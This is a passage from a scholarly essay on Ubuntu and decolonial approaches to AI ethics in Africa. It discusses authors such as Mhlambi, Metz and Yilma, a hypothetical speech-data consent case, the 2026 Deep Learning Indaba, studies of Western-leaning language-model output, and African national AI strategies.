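Authors who accept all this can still want very different things. In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) begin with a history familiar to decolonial writers, in which Congolese cobalt and African data help to power the AI industry while Africans have little say in its direction. They then argue that Ubuntu should reinforce the existing principles of AI ethics rather than replace them.

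Gwagwa and colleagues' reason is that the principles are vague. They cite a review by Jobin and colleagues, which found that guidelines around the world were converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed about what these words required. Gwagwa and colleagues think Ubuntu can help settle this by describing the virtues, procedures and outcomes to aim for. For justice, they want instructions on how to include the populations whose resources powered earlier industrial revolutions, and they want Africans to be asked on what terms they wish to take part. They concede that communitarian ethics is not unique to Africa, but expect "practical and symbolic benefit" from an African version.

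A company could do most of this and keep its assets, but Mollema wants much more. He uses Mbembe's term "disenclosure" for removing the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI sets up or strengthens. He expects this to disrupt the whole supply chain and with it the world economy.

Ubuntu authors also make radical arguments, and one of them, Mhlambi, is a decolonial author too. In a 2022 talk that Wright (2022) reports in *HAI Weekly Seminar Series*, he recalled the complaint of Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, that his country had won political but not economic independence. Mhlambi called the present situation corporate neocolonialism and put economic independence first. Samuel Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that communal values and human dignity, as African ethicists understand them, may directly conflict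 with companies' motives for adopting AI. If he is right, a company cannot simply add Ubuntu to its principles, because Ubuntu would count against its reasons for using the technology.

Still, many authors never explain which institutions would have to change. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a common pattern in which writers present a problem such as data colonialism, offer Ubuntu as the opposing philosophy, praise care and solidarity, and stop there.

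### One framework or many

Mollema sorts decolonial work on AI into four currents. Writers in the first map the minerals, labour and data behind a product, as Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler did for the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Those in the second expose AI's false universalism, the presentation of one culture's outlook as neutral, and he includes Mhlambi and Tiribelli's work on Ubuntu here. Those in the third, whose main figure is Dan McQuillan, resist the insecurity and violence that AI can bring to people's lives. The fourth current, which includes the 2020 paper, seeks the participation of affected groups.

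The division reflects a difference in method. Mhlambi and Tiribelli want to replace a concept, while Mohamed, Png and Isaac mainly want to change who takes part in research and design. But the people in the two currents overlap more than this division suggests. Mollema credits Birhane's paper on algorithmic colonisation with drawing attention to the criticism of false universalism, and his main source on participation is an article that Birhane wrote with Mohamed, Isaac and others.

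Mollema disagrees with Mhlambi and Tiribelli about whether decolonial AI can have a single framework. They think one is "infeasible" because colonisation took different forms and the ways of undoing it will vary as much. Mollema replies that local efforts share traits that a general theory can collect, and that purely local efforts fail. As evidence, he cites the decolonised states of the twentieth century that became neoliberal dictatorships.

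Even if those states failed because they lacked international support, this shows only that local movements need allies, not that the allies must share one theory. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused the Osaka Track on data flows without first agreeing on a philosophy of decolonisation. Mhlambi and Tiribelli can accept common traits and joint action and still doubt that one framework would fit every place. Mhlambi acknowledges, however, that a movement with so many views may lose its core meaning.

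Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, studies Ubuntu alongside the ethics of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, and of the Māori of New Zealand. She finds that mainstream AI ethics largely lacks the relational values of all three. To combine them with Western thought, she proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach in which a person learns to see through one eye with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge and through the other with those of Western knowledge.

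She calls this conciliatory ground, although she also accuses the mainstream of cognitive imperialism and epistemicide. The two positions are compatible if she objects to the dominance of Western ideas and not to the ideas themselves. But Two-Eyed Seeing is mainly a way of combining knowledge. It is less helpful when the two traditions imply different duties, or when both sides agree about the facts but one owns the computing infrastructure.

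### A hypothetical speech model

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company pays 2,000 speakers of an African language to read sentences aloud. Each speaker receives a clear explanation in that language, signs a consent form and may withdraw. The company trains a speech recognition model on the recordings and sells banks and phone companies access to it.

Someone who relies on individual consent will ask whether each speaker understood the terms, agreed freely, had her privacy protected and can really withdraw. Withdrawal is difficult because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If the company solves that problem, the project is acceptable on this view.

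A follower of Ubuntu will also ask about everyone who did not sign. The 2,000 speakers did not create the language alone, and the finished model will transcribe the calls of people who never met the company. It may help an illiterate farmer use a bank, or help a government listen in. Afrika Techno Policy describes a fitting approach to privacy, in which ethical use of data depends on collective responsibility, oversight and mutual recognition instead of isolated permissions. On Metz's account of communion, the company should share a project with the speakers and act to benefit them for their own sake. That takes time. Mhlambi told an interviewer that a process that looks for fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2020). According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sabelo Mhlambi*, he founded Bhala, a start-up that builds language technology for African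 languages, so he isn't against such products.

A critic of data colonialism will ask who owns the model, who profits and whether the community could have refused. The critic may see 2,000 signatures as a licence for extraction, obtained individually from people who could have bargained together.

Changing the details separates the verdicts:

| Version of the case | Individual consent | Ubuntu | Data colonialism |
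|---|---|---|---|
| The company deals only with the people it records and owns the model | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
| The company spends a year agreeing on uses with the wider community, builds the health line people ask for, and owns the model | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Still wrong |
| A speakers' cooperative owns the model and shares the income, but trained it on private recordings without asking the people in them | Wrong | Doubtful | Little to object to |

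Ubuntu arguments and critiques of data colonialism disagree about whether the year of consultation is enough to justify the company's ownership of what it builds. Metz's principle allows that ownership if the company treats people as partners and cares how they fare. Critics of data colonialism will answer that this treatment can end when the company gets a new owner. Mhlambi would probably agree with the critics because he puts economic independence first, but he needs the history of colonial economies as well as Ubuntu ethics to support that conclusion.

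Individual consent still matters in the cooperative, because local ownership does not give members a right to one another's private conversations. Communities also contain hierarchies, and the people who negotiate for a language may be its older male speakers. Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), whose work is discussed in Afrika Techno Policy, warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women. A woman who doesn't want her voice in the model needs a right to refuse that the community cannot waive. The sensible position is to require both her consent and the community's agreement, and then to debate ownership separately.

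### Sovereignty at the 2026 Indaba

African AI researchers now face versions of this case in their own work. Participants in a workshop at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba discussed what is distinctively African about African AI. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) is an organiser's account of that discussion. It is useful evidence of what participants cared about, but it is not a survey of African opinion.

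Participants thought discussions of sovereignty focused too much on data. A community might own all its recordings and still depend on foreign computing power, cloud storage and funding. If the cooperative in the invented case rented its servers abroad, a rent increase could close it down. Participants also wanted communities to receive direct economic benefits. Nigatu describes merely adding African languages to a large data collection as "borderline theatrical" inclusion. Gwagwa and colleagues would presumably agree that this falls short, but Nigatu's requirements for sovereignty, from infrastructure to economic return, go well beyond implementing ethical principles.

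Three groups of values emerged as African: relationality, cultural expression and communalism. These are close to Ubuntu, but they did not settle the workshop's main dispute, over speed. Some participants pointed to China and India, which had apparently escaped the influence of their colonial past in technology, with heavy government investment. Panellists replied that this progress had harmed people and the environment, and others asked for patience while African developers worked at a pace that communities could follow. Mhlambi's slow process gives people time to refuse, but while a language community deliberates for three years, a foreign company may release a model built from whatever audio it could find online.

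Chris Emezue presented the African AI Atlas, which uncovered 7.5 times more African data by looking beyond the usual repositories. Nigatu complains that Western standards of quality have led people to discard much of what African communities produce. Recognising this material would help African developers who are short of training data. It would also help foreign companies find it, so any speech recordings in it would need rules about who may use them before they became easy to download.

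## Whose values AI carries, and whether Ubuntu corrects the balance

Nigatu complains that Western standards of quality lead people to discard African material. This is a charge of epistemic injustice, a term the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In 2007 she described two forms of it.

*Testimonial injustice* occurs when listeners give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of who she is. For example, a hospital in Accra might ignore a nurse's report that a diagnostic app fails on dark skin until a foreign consultant says the same thing. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a society lacks the concepts that someone needs to understand her experience or explain it to others. Fricker's best-known example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed.

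In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma (2025) treats the neglect of African values in AI ethics as testimonial injustice, because people pass over these values because of where they come from, regardless of their merit. Hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to describe a wrong, may fit the case for Ubuntu better. The lending apps that Birhane described expose a borrower's friends, who never consented. A relational ethic provides a way to name what happened to the friends, which rules built around the borrower's own consent don't do well.

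Many writers who recommend Ubuntu for AI share an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems, and the guidelines for them, carry values.
2. These values come mostly from a few rich societies.
3. Other values are missing because of who holds them.
4. Including Ubuntu would repair this.

### Where the guidelines come from

Few people now dispute that AI carries values. An engineer who decides whether a hospital system should miss fewer sick patients or raise fewer false alarms has made a moral choice. A model's values appear only in what it tends to produce, unlike the values stated openly in a guideline, so we can learn little about either from evidence about the other.

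There is strong evidence that most AI ethics guidelines come from Western Europe and North America. Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2025) cite reviews showing this in *Understanding AI and power*, and Yilma adds that none of the recent comprehensive surveys found an AI ethics initiative from an African organisation. Van Norren (2022), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, describes a similar imbalance in the expert advice behind UNESCO's AI guidelines, which relied on precedents from the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

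A guideline's place of origin doesn't settle whether its content is foreign to people elsewhere. People in Lagos, for example, also object to discrimination. Van Norren is more helpful because she identifies where Ubuntu would change the content. On her reading, Ubuntu favours openness within the group over individual privacy, but calls for stronger protection of the group as a whole. A health app built on this view might show a patient's HIV status to her family but hide her village's infection rate from an insurer. A conventional app would keep her status from her family and might release the village's rate as an anonymous statistic. The two traditions therefore do differ, although many patients would have good reasons to prefer the conventional app.

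### Career advice for ten countries

Two recent studies looked for a similar imbalance in the output of language models. For *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025), Eze, Lunn and Berhane asked six models in April 2025 what students needed to know to get an entry-level computing job and how they should prepare. They asked each model once, in English, about each of ten African countries, including Egypt and Zambia. They checked each of the 60 answers for four things: the local technology industry, language or culture, national policy, and local institutions.

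The answers contained 85 of a possible 240 local references, or 35.4%. Llama 3 did best with 67.5%, followed by DeepSeek-V2 (50%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%), ChatGPT-4 (32.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (22.5%). Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than Llama, made no local references. The paper gives both 15 and 32 as the number of answers that scored zero, but 32 is inconsistent with its detailed results.

These scores show that much of the advice was generic, but not that it was Western. Eze and colleagues didn't ask about any Western country, and a model that leaves out Senegalese policy might also leave out Portuguese policy.

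The wording of the answers is better evidence of bias. Gemini and DeepSeek told Nigerian job seekers to network on LinkedIn, although personal referrals and community contacts matter a great deal in many African labour markets. ChatGPT-4 recommended Amazon and Google cloud certificates to Egyptians, but according to the study, exam fees and a shortage of test centres put these out of reach for many Africans. ChatGPT-4 also called Morocco bilingual in French and Arabic, omitting Amazigh, an official language since 2011.

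Ubuntu influenced how the researchers read the answers. For example, they looked for advice to mentor others or contribute to a local community. But none of the four scored items depends on Ubuntu. A careers adviser in Norway, for example, would also want the answers to mention local employers.

### Twelve names and four questions

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, looked for patterns that are harder to count. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, mostly in their free versions, to complete two stories, one about a character getting out of bed and the other about a character collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. They used twelve names that suggested different races and genders, which produced 96 stories. They also asked each model four questions about development, bringing the total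 to 112 outputs.

In one ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi Sithole, whose name is Zulu, straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him and whispers encouragement to himself before starting his day. Schalk, whose name is Afrikaans, plans to thank his teachers tomorrow, register in January and join the engineering society in February. McKenna and Tshuma found that Black characters tended to struggle against poverty, while white characters moved through institutions already open to them. The stories described women through their feelings and relationships and men through their projects.

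On development, all four models gave standard factors such as governance, infrastructure and education. None of their answers included the historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, or any reference to Frantz Fanon or the economist Samir Amin. One answer out of sixteen included Dambisa Moyo, who attacks foreign aid in her book *Dead Aid*.

The stories are weaker evidence than the development answers. McKenna and Tshuma call their study exploratory and don't report how many stories fit each pattern, so it is hard to tell how common each pattern is. The development answers are easier to check because a name either appears or doesn't. They reveal a default rather than a lack of information, because the models can write about African thinkers when asked. Context also changed the output. ChatGPT first placed a character called Sioux McKenna in a New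 York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna logged in as herself, it placed the character in Makhanda, where she works, drinking rooibos tea.

McKenna and Tshuma draw on Mhlambi to argue that models trained on Western data can't represent a person who is constituted by relationships. Yet they also criticise stories that define African characters by family sacrifice and communal obligation. They would presumably answer that these stories treat family as a burden to escape, whereas Ubuntu treats it as how someone becomes a person. That distinction is fair, but they don't say what a satisfactory story would look like, so a developer couldn't tell when the problem was fixed. Remedying Rodney's absence would take more economic history, which Ubuntu doesn't supply.

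The two studies therefore show, at most, that these models' default output leaned Western. Neither study compared a model that drew on Ubuntu with one that did not, and newer models have appeared since.

### Why the values are missing

A gap in the guidelines is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice caused it. It could have other causes, since most large AI companies and well-funded ethics institutes are in rich countries, and people tend to write from the traditions they know. Failing to consult someone may be unjust, but it is different from listening to her and not believing her.

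Africans held six of the 24 places in the expert group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. One of the values in the text is "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of the group, says the drafters added this clause to bring in Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism.

So the exclusion was not total, although the clause never names Ubuntu and a reader could easily miss it. Yilma suspects that UNESCO merely co-opted the idea, much as Adams feared that industry would co-opt decolonial thought. Van Norren adds that consulting Africans doesn't guarantee consulting African philosophers or sages, because many of the experts had a Western-style education.

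The remedy depends on why African values are left out of AI guidelines. If the cause is prejudice, the people who write the guidelines need to listen differently. If the main cause is money, they could listen fairly and still hear mostly from Europe and North America.

### Whether Ubuntu is clear, usable and African

Yilma mainly challenges the claim that Ubuntu would repair the imbalance. He asks whether Ubuntu is clear, whether designers can use it, and whether it is really African.

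Yilma objects that descriptions of Ubuntu are too generic to be clear. Gwagwa and colleagues list solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but these words also need defining. The best official attempt at a definition is Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. It calls on states to give African values serious consideration in their AI rules, and describes Ubuntu as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other". Yilma points out that the resolution lists "communitarian ethos" as a separate value, though Ubuntu is already communitarian, and that it also lists freedom from discrimination, which is not unique to Africa.

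This criticism works well against lists of virtues but less well against Metz, whose moral principle has defined terms and can be used to judge cases. Yilma discusses Metz's views on what makes an ethic African but doesn't test that principle.

The methods designers use to build values into technology require values with definite content, but nobody has explained how "a person is a person through other persons" should change a piece of software. Familiar principles have the same problem. "Fairness", for example, has several mathematical definitions, and engineers can't choose between them on technical grounds alone.

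The hardest question for Ubuntu's advocates is whether it represents Africa as a whole. They acknowledge that the concept is most prominent in southern Africa, and Yilma doubts that it has much influence even there. He cites Christian Gade's finding that South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission made no conscious attempt to use Ubuntu, which contradicts Metz's view that Ubuntu played a role in the commission's work. Metz's account of African ethics covers the beliefs of indigenous Black peoples, so it leaves out about a dozen North African members of the African Union.

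Metz replies that being African is a matter of degree. An idea is more African the more it draws on features that have long been prominent in sub-Saharan thought and practice. It needn't be found throughout the continent or be unique to it. This is a reasonable use of the word, and it justifies calling Ubuntu an African ethic. But an idea may be very African in this sense and still mean little to people in Cairo, so the definition doesn't show that Ubuntu can represent Africa as a whole.

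### What African governments wrote

Yilma also examined the five national AI strategies that African governments had published in English by 2024.

| Country | Treatment of ethics | Trace of Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | Wants a code of ethics but doesn't supply one | None |
| Egypt (2019, with a charter in 2023) | Adopts five principles common in OECD-style guidelines | None |
| Ghana (2022) | Plans to circulate guidance from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO | None |
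| Benin (2023) | Lists concepts including people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity | Similar values, without the name |
| Rwanda (2023) | Promises practical ethical guidelines | None |

Even Benin's similarity to Ubuntu may have another source. People, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five headings of the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, so solidarity is the main remaining link to Ubuntu.

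The sample is small and omits strategies in French, such as Senegal's, and anything after 2024. It also omits South Africa, where one would most expect a reference to Ubuntu. But South Africa led work on a 2021 blueprint for African AI strategies, with German funding, and Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu in it.

The African Union's continental strategy of July 2024 says that future ethics guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". Yilma thinks "respect" requires only that AI not damage Ubuntu, not that anyone use it to design or govern AI. The strategy's definition of Ubuntu is also doubtful, because Metz's principle honours each individual's capacity for communion and doesn't rank the community above the individual. In April 2025 the African Commission published a draft of the study it had promised in Resolution 473. The draft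 praises Ubuntu but leaves African states and other stakeholders to work out which values AI should embody.

Prejudice among Western listeners can't fully explain why African ministries left Ubuntu out of their own documents. Yilma suggests they did so because officials in charge of digital affairs led the drafting and may have had little background in ethics. A decolonial critic would ask why those officials took the OECD as their model.

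### Whether people still live by it

In 2013 the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that Ubuntu belonged to a way of life that no longer exists. According to Yilma, they argued that industrialisation and modernity have displaced the "natural and traditional context" in which it made sense. An ethic of small communities whose members depend on one another may offer little guidance in a city of strangers.

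A survey of people who work with or study AI gives this argument some support. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, questioned 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that everyone must consider family, neighbours and colleagues because "no one makes it on their own in life". They split over the statement that people have a right to do whatever they want and should ignore how their communities might judge them. In Zambia 83% disagreed, as did 60% in Ethiopia and 52% in Nigeria, but 55% in Namibia and 53% in South Africa agreed.

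Surprisingly, respondents from two southern African countries leaned towards individualism, even though Ubuntu comes from that region. The numbers are weak evidence, however, because most respondents had links to two workshops on trust in AI, 90% had degrees, and some of the national groups were very small. The survey also suggests that relational values have survived among educated professionals, which would be unexpected if Matolino and Kwindingwi's argument were right.

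Whether Africans hold Ubuntu's values matters a great deal if the reason for recommending Ubuntu is that AI should reflect the values Africans hold. If the reason is instead that Ubuntu is a good account of how to treat people, a decline in its influence is no objection, just as widespread lying is no objection to honesty. The charge of epistemic injustice supports the first reason, while Metz's philosophy rests on the second.

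### Turning Ubuntu into design principles

In a 2025 essay for Afrika Techno Policy, Anye Nyamnjoh complained of writers who praise Ubuntu and stop there. Nyamnjoh suggests asking what Ubuntu "is allowed to do", for instance whether it changes anyone's obligations or how institutions govern AI.

One of the essay's better examples concerns companies that put data operations and electronic waste in Africa because regulation is weak there. The usual analysis is that safeguards are lacking, but Mensah and van Wynsberghe use Ubuntu to argue that the companies breach the duties that peoples and generations owe one another. That breach would remain even if the host government had signed a contract. Nyamnjoh nevertheless thinks their account includes too little about procedure.

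Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, provide the procedure. They treat trust as a moral relationship that developers and communities build over time, and propose four principles:

- **Communitarianism:** the people a system affects take part in the main decisions about it.
- **Respect for others:** developers uphold everyone's dignity and seek the community's consent as well as the individual's.
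- **Integrity:** developers do what is right even where no law requires it, and repair the harm they cause.
- **Design publicity:** developers explain from the start what the system is for and why they built it that way.

They apply these to each stage of development, with an imagined tool that advises doctors on antibiotics as the example. Clinicians, pharmacists and patients first agree on a goal, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. Communities and clinicians help choose the data, and patients can refuse further use of their records without penalty. Doctors and patients help design the tool's explanations. After release, a dashboard shows how often the tool fails, and the developers can restore an earlier version if an update makes it worse.

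This answers Yilma's question about usability better than any list of virtues. But most of these steps are good participatory design, and a hospital in Denmark could follow them without knowing about Ubuntu.

Ubuntu makes more difference in the other example, an AI tutor. Amugongo and colleagues hold that the tutor must not replace teachers, because education is a communal process of growth as well as a transfer of knowledge. That rule would apply even if pupils learned more algebra from the machine. A developer can see from it exactly what not to build, and people can disagree with it. Parents at a village school with no mathematics teacher, for example, might well want the tutor. Amugongo and colleagues admit that they have no measures for evaluating trust, so nobody yet knows whether their method increases it.

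### Six gaps and more than one tradition

*Whose responsibility?* (Eke, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 works on responsible AI in Africa, including journal articles, blogs and reports, and sorts the criticisms in them into six groups. One group concerns the lack of African values. Four others concern a lack of African ways of knowing, datasets, locally relevant algorithms, and expertise and funding, and the sixth concerns imbalances of power. The review doesn't test whether the criticisms are right.

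The paper interprets the gaps through Quijano's theory. Treating European ideas of ethics as universal is coloniality of knowledge. The concentration of data, money and infrastructure in the Global North is coloniality of power. Treating Africans as recipients of AI and never as its creators is coloniality of being, the ranking of colonised people as less than fully modern.

On this reading, Ubuntu could fill only part of the gap. Hausa has an estimated 60 to 80 million speakers and is mostly absent from AI research and products. A company that adopted Ubuntu would have better reasons to consult those speakers, but it would still need recordings, engineers and money to serve them.

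Eke and colleagues also decline to treat Ubuntu as the representative of African values. They set it beside *Ujamaa*, the cooperative socialism of Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, and *Umunna*, an Igbo idea centred on kinship. They warn that replacing Western values with African ones would create a new centre and repeat the old exclusion. They want several traditions to coexist, with none as the standard for the rest.

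This answers Yilma's objection that Ubuntu can't represent a whole continent, but it makes his demand for definite principles harder to satisfy. The health app must either show a patient's HIV status to her family or withhold it. Developers could let each community or each patient choose, but those options also reflect different values, and someone has to decide between them before the app is released.
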